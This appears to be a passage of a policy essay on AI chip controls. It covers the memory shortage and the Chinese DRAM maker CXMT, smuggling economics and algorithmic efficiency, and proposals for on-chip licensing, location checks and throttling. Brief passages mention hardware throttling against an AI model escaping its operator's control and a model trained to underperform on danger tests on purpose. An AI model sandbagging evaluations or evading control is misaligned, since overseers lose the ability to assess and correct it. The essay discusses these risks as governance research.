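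The visit took place from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It does not mention Apple, memory or export controls on chips.

In *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026) described the visit as light on substance. They reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two countries had agreed to exempt some goods from their trade disputes, including American imports of consumer and non-sensitive goods. He promised more details of the trade agreements the following Monday. Such an exemption would do little for Apple's plan, because the devices with Chinese memory would stay in China.

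The administration does not appear to have announced a decision on Apple's request. Lutnick's objection is its last clear public position. Apple can still legally buy standard chips from both companies.

### Would Apple's orders strengthen CXMT?

CXMT has grown rapidly without Apple. Higher memory prices increase its income whoever buys the chips. Its revenue rose 874 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*. It also raised money by listing its shares in Shanghai in July.

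Yang (2026), in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, argues that CXMT's limited capacity could leave Apple without the supply it wants even if Washington approves the deal. Zafar (2026), in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*, adds that Chinese phone makers, which are also short of DRAM, would get CXMT's chips first.

Suppose CXMT makes 100 units of memory and sells them all to Chinese phone makers. If Apple buys 20 of those units, it needs 20 fewer from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. But the Chinese phone makers are now 20 units short and will try to buy the ones Apple no longer needs. Apple's supply is more secure, but the total supply of memory hasn't changed, so prices would fall only if Apple's orders led CXMT to produce more.

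Blocking Apple's purchases therefore costs CXMT little revenue during the shortage, but it could matter more later. Apple's approval would help CXMT persuade other foreign customers that its chips are reliable, and a long contract would give it steady orders after prices fall. The senators' concern about the period after the shortage is stronger than their argument about current prices.

Even then, the United States can keep CXMT out of only part of the market. Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026) reports that the company is trying to expand overseas and has told investors that American restrictions have limited impact. The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list* points out that the European Union has no large-scale DRAM production and no equivalent of the Pentagon's list. European manufacturers that buy from CXMT still risk being affected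 by future American restrictions.

Chinese commentators argue that the restrictions mainly hurt the United States. *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who call the restrictions "self-imposed shackles" on American industry. That is an exaggeration, since Apple is legally allowed to buy the chips. But buying them would hurt it politically, and Apple's lobbying suggests that it wants the option.

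The greater danger for AI controls is that CXMT will spend its profits on learning to make HBM. If it made HBM in large volumes, American limits on HBM sales to China would matter less, even if officials never relaxed them.

### The reward for smuggling

A shortage could also make it more profitable to smuggle AI accelerators, although this is less certain than it first appears. A smuggler's expected profit on a chip is roughly:

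profit = price in China − price elsewhere − cost of moving it − (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

Suppose, for illustration, that an accelerator costs $30,000 elsewhere and sells for $45,000 in China. Smuggling it there costs $5,000, and the smuggler has a 10 per cent chance of losing $60,000. The expected profit is $4,000. If a shortage raises both prices by half, the gap between them grows from $15,000 to $22,500 and the expected profit rises to $11,500. But if both prices rise by $15,000, the expected profit is still $4,000.

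A shortage therefore increases the smuggler's reward only if it raises prices in China by more than it raises the smuggler's costs. A shortage can also make chips harder for smugglers to get, because a manufacturer with a long waiting list can more easily turn away an unfamiliar company, though a smuggler can still buy from a legitimate customer who wants to resell.

### Have the rules on AI chips changed?

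The shortage does not seem to have led the United States to relax any rule on AI chips. The January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200 is the most plausible exception, but officials presented it as support for American technology, and its supply conditions make scarcity a reason to limit exports.

American officials cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese companies shortly after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* notes that the January policy already allowed officials to clear such sales. Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

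China may also have little interest in pressing for looser rules. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, argues that American controls help Beijing by forcing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. On this view, Beijing can tolerate the existing controls while its suppliers catch up, as long as Washington does not suddenly tighten the rules.

Since then, the United States has mostly moved towards tighter controls. The November rule on remote access added restrictions, and Congress is considering three more export-control bills.

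Even the dispute over ordinary memory has not produced a clear relaxation. In June, during the shortage, the Pentagon kept CXMT and YMTC on its list and added more than 60 other entities. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) puts the new total at 188. The only official step toward relaxation was the February notice, which the Pentagon quickly withdrew.

Pressure from memory buyers may not spread to AI chips, because companies hurt by the memory shortage have no obvious reason to support looser rules on those chips. Nvidia would gain from selling more accelerators to China, but Apple and carmakers would not. They could even lose, because additional accelerators made for export would compete with their products for memory.

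Controls on chipmaking equipment are more exposed to this pressure. Memory buyers would benefit if CXMT could import more American machines and increase its output, but the same expansion could help it make HBM. The industry associations' request to address "regulatory barriers" could eventually lead to calls to loosen these controls, though there is little sign of that in Congress, where the MATCH Act would tighten them further.

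## The case that controls lose force whatever the supply

Some critics of hardware controls think chip supply will matter less each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. A limit on hardware would then lose force even if nobody smuggled chips and the shortage never ended.

### How fast the hardware requirement falls

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. If the requirement falls by a constant factor, g, every year, then:

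computation needed after t years = starting computation ÷ gᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates g at about six. It converts scores from many benchmarks to a single scale, which allows comparisons between models never tested on the same questions.

Suppose a consumer graphics card sustains 100 trillion operations a second, a third of the peak 16-bit speed of a chip at the main US export threshold. In a year, or 31.5 million seconds, the card performs about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations. The table starts from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train and shows how many of these cards could do the same job in a year. The last column assumes slower progress (g = 3).

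| Years from now | Operations needed (g = 6) | Cards running for a year (g = 6) | Cards running for a year (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 31,700 | 31,700 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 | 10,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 880 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 24 | 390 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 | 130 |

A single card would be enough in just under six years at the faster rate, or in more than nine at the slower rate.

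On these figures, a shortage causes only a short delay. A developer who can afford only half as many chips because of high prices would make up the difference in less than five months if g is six, or less than eight months if g is three.

Rules that exempt small clusters weaken for the same reason. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for some data centres above 12 million TPP. A cluster with a tenth of that computing power would need more than four years at full speed to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. After two years of sixfold annual progress, it could train an equally capable model in 43 days.

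Sixfold is at the high end of published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three lower ones. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four in 2025. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold each year, and estimated about threefold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Their figure is for the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

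The formula also assumes that an improvement helps small projects as much as large ones, which is often untrue. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become more useful as runs grow. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson is writing about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but the same problem affects the lower rows of the table. Researchers measure most progress on very large runs, so someone with four graphics cards would probably benefit less than the formula predicts.

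### Anthropic's figures on training computation

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). The disclosure gives the argument some unusually direct support, as AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

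Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude needed and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his warning that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

Some of the gains come after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. A limit based only on pretraining would miss these gains, but reinforcement learning also uses chips, so a limit on total computation could still cover it.

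Anthropic needed computation to develop the methods as well as to train the models, so a rival with enough chips for one run of 10²⁶ operations might not have been able to produce the same models. McCandlish still describes computing resources as an important foundation of AI research. Restricting chips can slow a rival's experiments even when the final training run is fairly small, but it does less to stop a rival from copying methods that someone else has already found.

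The figures also cover only most of the models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods could reproduce it with a third of that. If this outsider's estimate is right, training a model like Fable 5.0 would still take a full year on about 32,000 of the graphics cards in the earlier example.

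When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish said that the higher threshold could miss capable models, and that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes its training is more efficient.

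Efficiency gains would cancel a tenfold cut in a threshold in about 15 months if g is six, or about 25 months if g is three. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold again to cover the same capability.

Each reduction in the threshold brings in more developers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, objected in November 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller companies and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks said the leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more. Sacks and Anthropic can both be right if the strongest models use far more computation than most. In that case, a single threshold is unlikely to cover all the capable models without also covering small developers.

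Kaplan would rely less on any one number. Anthropic proposes that outside evaluators test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and look at how much of the work of building new systems AI does. These evaluations are harder than counting operations, and a developer in a hostile country could refuse them. Chip controls at least do not depend on that developer's cooperation.

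### Distillation

A developer can also save computation through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model, or teacher, answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out. The developer then trains a smaller student model to produce similar answers. The student can learn a method of solving problems without the long trial and error that the teacher needed to find it.

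Epoch AI's data suggests how much this can help. In September 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 33 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of the same model that it had trained on the outputs of its much larger model, R1. That version scored 62 per cent, although it was the same size and needed no more memory to run.

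Chip controls do not address distillation directly. The student model's developer needs some hardware, but someone else's hardware has already done the expensive part of the work. The developer can get the teacher model's answers by paying for access or, if the teacher's owner has published its weights (the file of trained parameters), by downloading and running it. Preventing this would take controls on accounts and model weights as well as chips.

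Distillation is mostly a way of catching up, because someone must first train the teacher model. A country that relied on it would struggle to take the lead, but could stay closer to the leaders than its supply of chips would suggest.

### What one graphics card can run

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it, and for a home user the main limit is the card's memory. Epoch AI calculates the memory needed as:

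memory = weights + KV cache + overhead

The KV cache stores the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far, so it grows as the conversation gets longer. Overhead covers the supporting software. Epoch AI assumes that users compress the weights to about four bits each, or 0.54 bytes including extras.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 can hold a model with up to about 27 billion parameters. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, or about 22.4 gibibytes, the slightly larger unit that software uses. A model of that size takes 13.6 gibibytes for its weights, 6.6 for a cache of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 2 for overhead, a total of 22.2. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, which raises the limit to about 40 billion parameters.

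Long reasoning takes up much of that space. Some models write 20,000 tokens before they answer, which would grow the cache to about 15 gibibytes. The RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters. Users can compress the model further or keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but they lose quality or speed.

Despite these limits, home users have not been far behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open model for a single top gaming card matched the best model in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average delay depended on the test:

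- Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several benchmarks: 6.3 months
- MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge and reasoning: 7.3 months
- GPQA-Diamond: 7.4 months
- LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer: 12.4 months.

LM Arena may give the longest delay because small models do better on standard tests than in ordinary use. In April 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-4 from ten months earlier scored 31 per cent, though Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. But people on LM Arena still preferred GPT-4, and no model for one card overtook it there until Google's Gemma 2 27B did in June 2024.

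*How far behind are open models*, a study of open models of any size, found a similar pattern. These models were four to six months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The true delay for one card is plausibly closer to a year than to six months.

Many of the models in Epoch AI's comparison came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. American chip controls had not stopped these companies from training strong small models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, chip controls also do little to limit who uses it.

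### Has the shortage lengthened the delay?

Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices, so they don't show whether that rise has changed how long it takes before a good gaming card can match the best AI models. If the delay is still 6 to 12 months, such a card can now run models about as capable as the best of early 2026.

The shortage has made the cards more expensive. At average DRAM prices, the memory in an RTX 5090 would have cost about $370 more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so fewer people can afford a new card.

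But the delay depends on what the best affordable card can run, and higher prices do not reduce the memory on cards that people already own. Epoch AI gives three reasons why home users have kept up: developers of open models have increased their computation about as quickly as the leaders, distillation works well, and newer cards can hold larger models. Expensive memory directly affects only the last. The move from the RTX 4090 to the 5090 raised the limit on model size from 27 to 40 billion parameters. If Nvidia responds to high prices by keeping its next card at 32 gigabytes, home users will miss a similar increase, but the models that fit will continue to improve.

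Before the shortage, models that run on a single card gained about 125 points a year on LM Arena, while the best models gained 80. The delay before single-card models match the best ones would grow only if the shortage slowed their progress considerably. The shortage probably affects how many people can run such models more than how capable the models are.

### Training outside data centres

Training a model takes far more memory per parameter than running one, so someone who can run a model at home may not be able to train one. During training, the computer must also store how each parameter should change and a record of recent changes. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, roughly 30 times the 0.54 bytes needed to run a compressed model. Training a model with 27 billion parameters this way would take about 430 gigabytes, or at least 14 cards with 32 gigabytes each.

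Those cards must also exchange their results. Suppose they are in different homes, and each uploads a 54-gigabyte update (two bytes for each of 27 billion parameters) over a 50-megabit-per-second connection. One upload would take 2.4 hours, and 10,000 would take 2.7 years. The links between chips in a data centre are thousands of times faster.

Developers can reduce this problem by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used these methods to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, and the machines were data-centre servers rather than home computers. The run is better evidence that a developer could split a project among several small data centres than that volunteers could train a leading model on gaming PCs.

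Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a model close to the state of the art across a large number of home computers. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten found that renting out an RTX 4070 gaming card for AI training would earn only a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of electricity. This is only one case, but it fits the view that slow connections and limited memory make scattered cards much less useful than their combined speed implies.

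Someone could instead put thousands of gaming cards in one building. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically slower at AI than data-centre chips and may offer better value. They expect legal and practical problems to keep large companies from using them, and think intelligence agencies would notice a purchase big enough to matter. Their reasoning is more convincing for 30,000 cards than for the 150 in the table's third year.

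### Why controls may still work on the best models

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that greater efficiency gives more people access to a given capability and also lets developers with the largest clusters build more capable models than before. Hardware controls could therefore remain effective for the most capable models even as older capabilities spread.

Suppose one developer has enough hardware for 10²⁶ operations and another has enough for 10²⁴. If both become six times as efficient, the first still has a hundred times as much effective computation. The second can match what the first does today only after a delay:

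delay = log(hardware ratio) ÷ log(g)

With a ratio of 100, the delay is about 2.6 years if g is six and 4.2 years if it is three. Controls that maintain the ratio still provide a lead, but faster progress shortens it, and distillation can shorten it further. However, as Davidson points out, the developer with more hardware may gain more from each new technique, which would lengthen the lead.

Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that international rules should govern a moving frontier instead of trying to keep a fixed capability out of reach forever. While the rules delay a capability's spread, the developers with the best models can use them to improve defences, so that the capability is less dangerous by the time it becomes widespread. For example, a company could use its model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have one that is equally good at finding them.

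Whether this reply succeeds depends on the threat. In a military contest between two countries, relative strength matters, so a constant hundredfold advantage in hardware remains valuable. The same is true if the main danger is losing control of the most advanced systems. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. Controls can only delay that danger, and they are worthwhile only if people use the time to prepare.

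Aarne and Petrie also assume that criminals with a few graphics cards would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models, because an agreement would protect those weights. But Epoch AI found that companies have been publishing models that run on one card and match the best models of a year earlier. To keep such models from criminals, an agreement would have to restrict the publication of weights, which is a control on models rather than hardware.

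### Home computers and personal liberty

To keep a fixed capability out of reach, regulators would have to lower their hardware limits as efficiency improved. In the earlier example, a limit that started at 31,700 graphics cards would have to fall to a single card within six to ten years, and the government would then be regulating home computers.

Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement to slow AI development, has made this a practical dispute. Under the plan, as quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, governments would consider limits on consumer hardware if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They might cap and trade the right to own powerful consumer chips, require makers to redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both.

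When the blog argued that regulating AI chips would not create a surveillance state, some readers disagreed strongly. One feared having to register a home server and opposed "anything that restricts what I can plausibly run on a normal 120V outlet". Others objected to computers that would restrict what their owners could do with them. Another compared AI chips with uranium. Unlike enrichment plants, which are clearly different from anything in a home, AI chips are specialised versions of processors that billions of people own.

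Readers also described how limits might spread. Chipmakers would design products just below any threshold, and those products would become the cheapest legal way to train AI. Regulators would respond with a broader rule. The United States similarly tightened its export rules in 2023 in response to Nvidia's A800 and H800. An agency that decides who may own fast processors could also abuse that power, for instance by denying them to political opponents or the press.

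Defenders of the plan reply that AI chips differ enough from ordinary ones for a rule to separate them with a wide safety margin. They point to other laws that work despite drawing a somewhat arbitrary line. The current American rule does exempt most gaming cards. But the reply is weaker for the future described in Plan A, in which ordinary hardware has become good enough to train dangerous models.

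Redesigning consumer chips would also be difficult, because graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers. A maker could slow the operations that AI uses most, but other software would also run somewhat worse. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards, and miners later found ways around the limit.

A better approach is to exempt consumer graphics cards while watching for anyone who stockpiles them, as Aarne and Petrie recommend. They point out that governments could not realistically recall the cards people already own, so restricting new ones would inconvenience ordinary buyers without doing much to stop criminals. At most, they suggest rewarding manufacturers for designs with limited uses, such as game consoles, or lightly taxing features, such as fast networking, that make cards useful in large clusters.

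With this exemption, regulators could still control the best models by raising their hardware limits as the leaders' clusters grew, but they could not keep today's capabilities restricted permanently. A control meant to do that would eventually fail unless it intruded more and more on private computing.

The shortage has made the choice less urgent. Plan A proposes considering limits if consumer hardware production doubles, and PC shipments are falling instead. But the shortage does not slow improvements in algorithms, which could make the cards already in people's homes more useful for training each year.

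## The case for building controls into the chips

Export rules apply only when a chip is sold, but chips keep working for years, and governments may later learn of dangers they did not foresee. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms therefore think that a lasting control must be built into the chip.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making biological weapons. Governments could ban new chip sales the same day, but the ban would not affect chips that companies already owned. If those chips had a suitable built-in mechanism, governments could restrict them too.

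Hardware controls might also help rival countries reach agreements. Two governments might be willing to limit AI training, but neither would want the other's inspectors examining its models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a device to each chip that could confirm compliance without revealing anything else about the chip's work.

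### Location checks

The simplest proposal is to have each chip prove roughly where it is:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

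maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2). A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 30 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer as long as the key stays inside the chip.

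Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could sign the replies. But the check does not show what the chip is doing or whether someone in another country is renting time on it.

Nvidia already has similar software. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

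On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud providers outside the United States to run the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether they are in authorised places. The deployment is small. About six times as many H200s were in storage in Hong Kong that month. Nvidia does not appear to have published how often the software detects a diverted chip or raises a false alarm.

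### Licences that expire

A location check only provides information, whereas offline licensing would slow a chip down unless it held a valid licence, which is a short message signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1 per cent of its performance. Once the licences expired, a smuggler with 10,000 such chips would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones.

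The owner could deliver each licence on a storage device, so the chip would never have to go online. The issuer would not need to find a smuggled chip to limit it, because the chip would slow down unless someone renewed its licence.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a firmware update might add licensing to existing accelerators. The chips would need secure boot, which rejects firmware the manufacturer has not signed, and protection against reinstalling an older version. Only the manufacturer can sign the update, so the scheme depends on its cooperation. Regulators could make each license renewal conditional on evidence that the owner had followed the rules since the last one.

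The H100 already has secure boot and cryptographic keys that are fused in at the factory, and Intel has sold a service, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features for a fee. But a licensing system that could withstand tampering by an owner with a well-equipped laboratory is still a proposal.

### A secure processor that enforces agreed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious design. Petrie and colleagues describe how they would work:

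1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure, along with a second chip called a guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out.
3. It keeps signed records of the work, such as the number of operations in a training run.
4. Guarantee processors in different machines combine their records into a single claim, for instance that a run stayed below an agreed limit. They do not reveal the exact number of operations or anything about the model.
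5. If the owner or a government has set rules, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks them.
6. Every few months it must install an update, or the AI chip stops working.
7. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip for good.

The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a national regulator or a group of governments that all have to agree. Updating the rules would partly solve the problem of algorithmic efficiency, since governments could lower a limit on training computation in chips they had allowed companies to buy years earlier.

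Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions. Building them into the AI chip or its circuit board gives the best security but takes years. A separately made part could be added to existing machines sooner, but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect. Firmware and ordinary software would be faster still, but would rely on the machines' existing security. The network card is a promising part to replace, because data passes through it on the way to other machines and an outside company might be able to make the new version.

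Only parts of this exist. Developers have built a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. In 2025, two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on software to produce a credible record of how someone trained a model. Nvidia's H100 offers confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the machine's owner. But Ansari found in April 2026 that such systems did not yet work across many GPUs, and the largest training runs use thousands.

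Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. Some rules also depend on unsolved research problems. For example, a guarantee processor could confirm that a model scored below a danger threshold on a test, but the developer might have trained the model to do badly on purpose.

The plan for getting flexHEGs adopted has also weakened. Petrie and colleagues expected two forces to drive development: AI companies' desire to protect their models from theft, and American export rules that would have required strict security in some foreign data centres from 2026. Those requirements were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States stopped enforcing a month after the flexHEG proposal came out.

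### Off-switches embedded across the chip

A single guarantee processor gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's alternative is to scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a minor but essential task such as routing data. Each block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises use of the chip.
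3. The authoriser signs the number, which turns it into a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The chip is designed to stop working unless it keeps receiving new licences, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that a smuggler has hidden and disconnected. Old licences can't be reused, since each one matches a single random number. To bypass this control, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks that enforce it without damaging the circuits around them.

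The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each block will need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against physical attacks, but even blocks twice that size would use only about 1 per cent of the chip's transistors.

Running the system could be harder than fitting it into the chips. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each block needs two licences a day. At that rate, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences a day, and a long failure at the authoriser would shut down legitimate data centres. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, backup copies of the signing keys and other ways of delivering licences if the network fails. Nobody appears to have made a chip with these blocks yet.

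### Hardware that slows AI work on command

Turning off a chip also stops any harmless work it is doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing AI work instead. It mainly addresses the risk of an AI model escaping its operator's control, whereas licences and location checks mostly target owners who should not have the chip.

The design restricts the chip's fast memory, which holds data the processor is about to use. Ma and Forzani simulated Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020. They tested it on "prefill," the stage when a language model reads the user's prompt, and "decode," the stage when it writes the answer piece by piece.

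Cutting the shared cache (a store of recently used data) to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by up to 80 per cent and barely affected decoding. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond reduced decode speed by 80 per cent and left prefill almost unchanged. With an 80 per cent cut in speed, a task takes five times as long. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. The extra circuitry used fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

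These are good results for such a cheap change, but they come from a simulation of an older chip running models, so they do not show how well throttling would work during training. The design also does not specify who decides to slow a chip or how they would know that a model was misbehaving. Slowing a dangerous model gives people more time to respond but does not make its actions safe.

### How ready are the designs?

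Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems exist, and "near-term" means only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to being built. The table compares the ratings with what exists now.

| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
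| Location checks in software | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Proposals | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | Secure boot and factory-fused keys | Requires R&D, though existing security features offer a near-term start |
| FlexHEGs | Power-measurement prototype | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuit design on paper | Requires R&D |
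| Training runs that several governments must approve | Concept | Speculative |
| Throttling | Simulation | Not rated |

The ratings date from April 2026. Nvidia's November requirement suggests that basic software location checks are now deployable. Ma and Forzani's throttling design, published in July, would probably count as "requires R&D" on the same scale.

How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari thinks existing techniques could stop companies that only want to avoid fees or paperwork. Better-funded groups could attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. A hostile state could probably defeat almost any single chip, but would struggle to defeat thousands. It would gain more by secretly tampering with the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

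A mechanism can therefore be useful even if it can be broken. It has to make cheating more expensive than complying for most owners, and leave evidence when a state cheats. Ansari compares this to nuclear safeguards, where inspectors cannot physically stop someone from moving material, so they rely on seals and records to reveal it. That may be enough for an international agreement, because the other side can respond. Detection is less reassuring when the aim is to stop someone from using a few hundred chips even once.

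### How growth in demand affects coverage

A mechanism built into new chips does nothing about the installed base, the chips already sold and still working. How soon the new chips outweigh the old ones depends on how fast total capacity grows. If the installed base doubles every D months and nothing retires, capacity after t months is 2^(t/D) times what it was when the mechanism was introduced. The old chips' share shrinks to 2^(−t/D), and the rest carries the mechanism:

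coverage = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The table compares that pace with a much slower one.

| Months after introduction | Coverage, doubling every 9 months | Coverage, doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37% | 16% |
| 12 | 60% | 29% |
| 18 | 75% | 41% |
| 24 | 84% | 50% |
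| 36 | 94% | 65% |

Epoch AI's figure is the growth rate of new sales, while the formula uses the growth rate of the whole installed base. The two rates are equal if sales have grown at a constant rate for long enough. Sales grew faster in 2023, so older chips make up a little less of the total than they would have under constant growth, and coverage would rise slightly faster than the formula predicts.

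The formula also assumes that every new chip has the mechanism from the first day. If only 80 per cent of new capacity had it, for example because Chinese factories made the rest, coverage after 18 months would be 60 per cent instead of 75. Retiring old chips would raise coverage.

The boom in AI chips helps the case for on-chip controls, because a mechanism would take much longer to spread if sales stopped growing. But fast growth also means that more chips are sold without the mechanism during any delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add integrated hardware to all the leading designs. If capacity doubled every nine months in the meantime, the installed capacity without the mechanism would be 2.5 times its present size after one year and 40 times after four. Growth that fast may not last, partly because the chips would need a significant share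 of the world's electricity.

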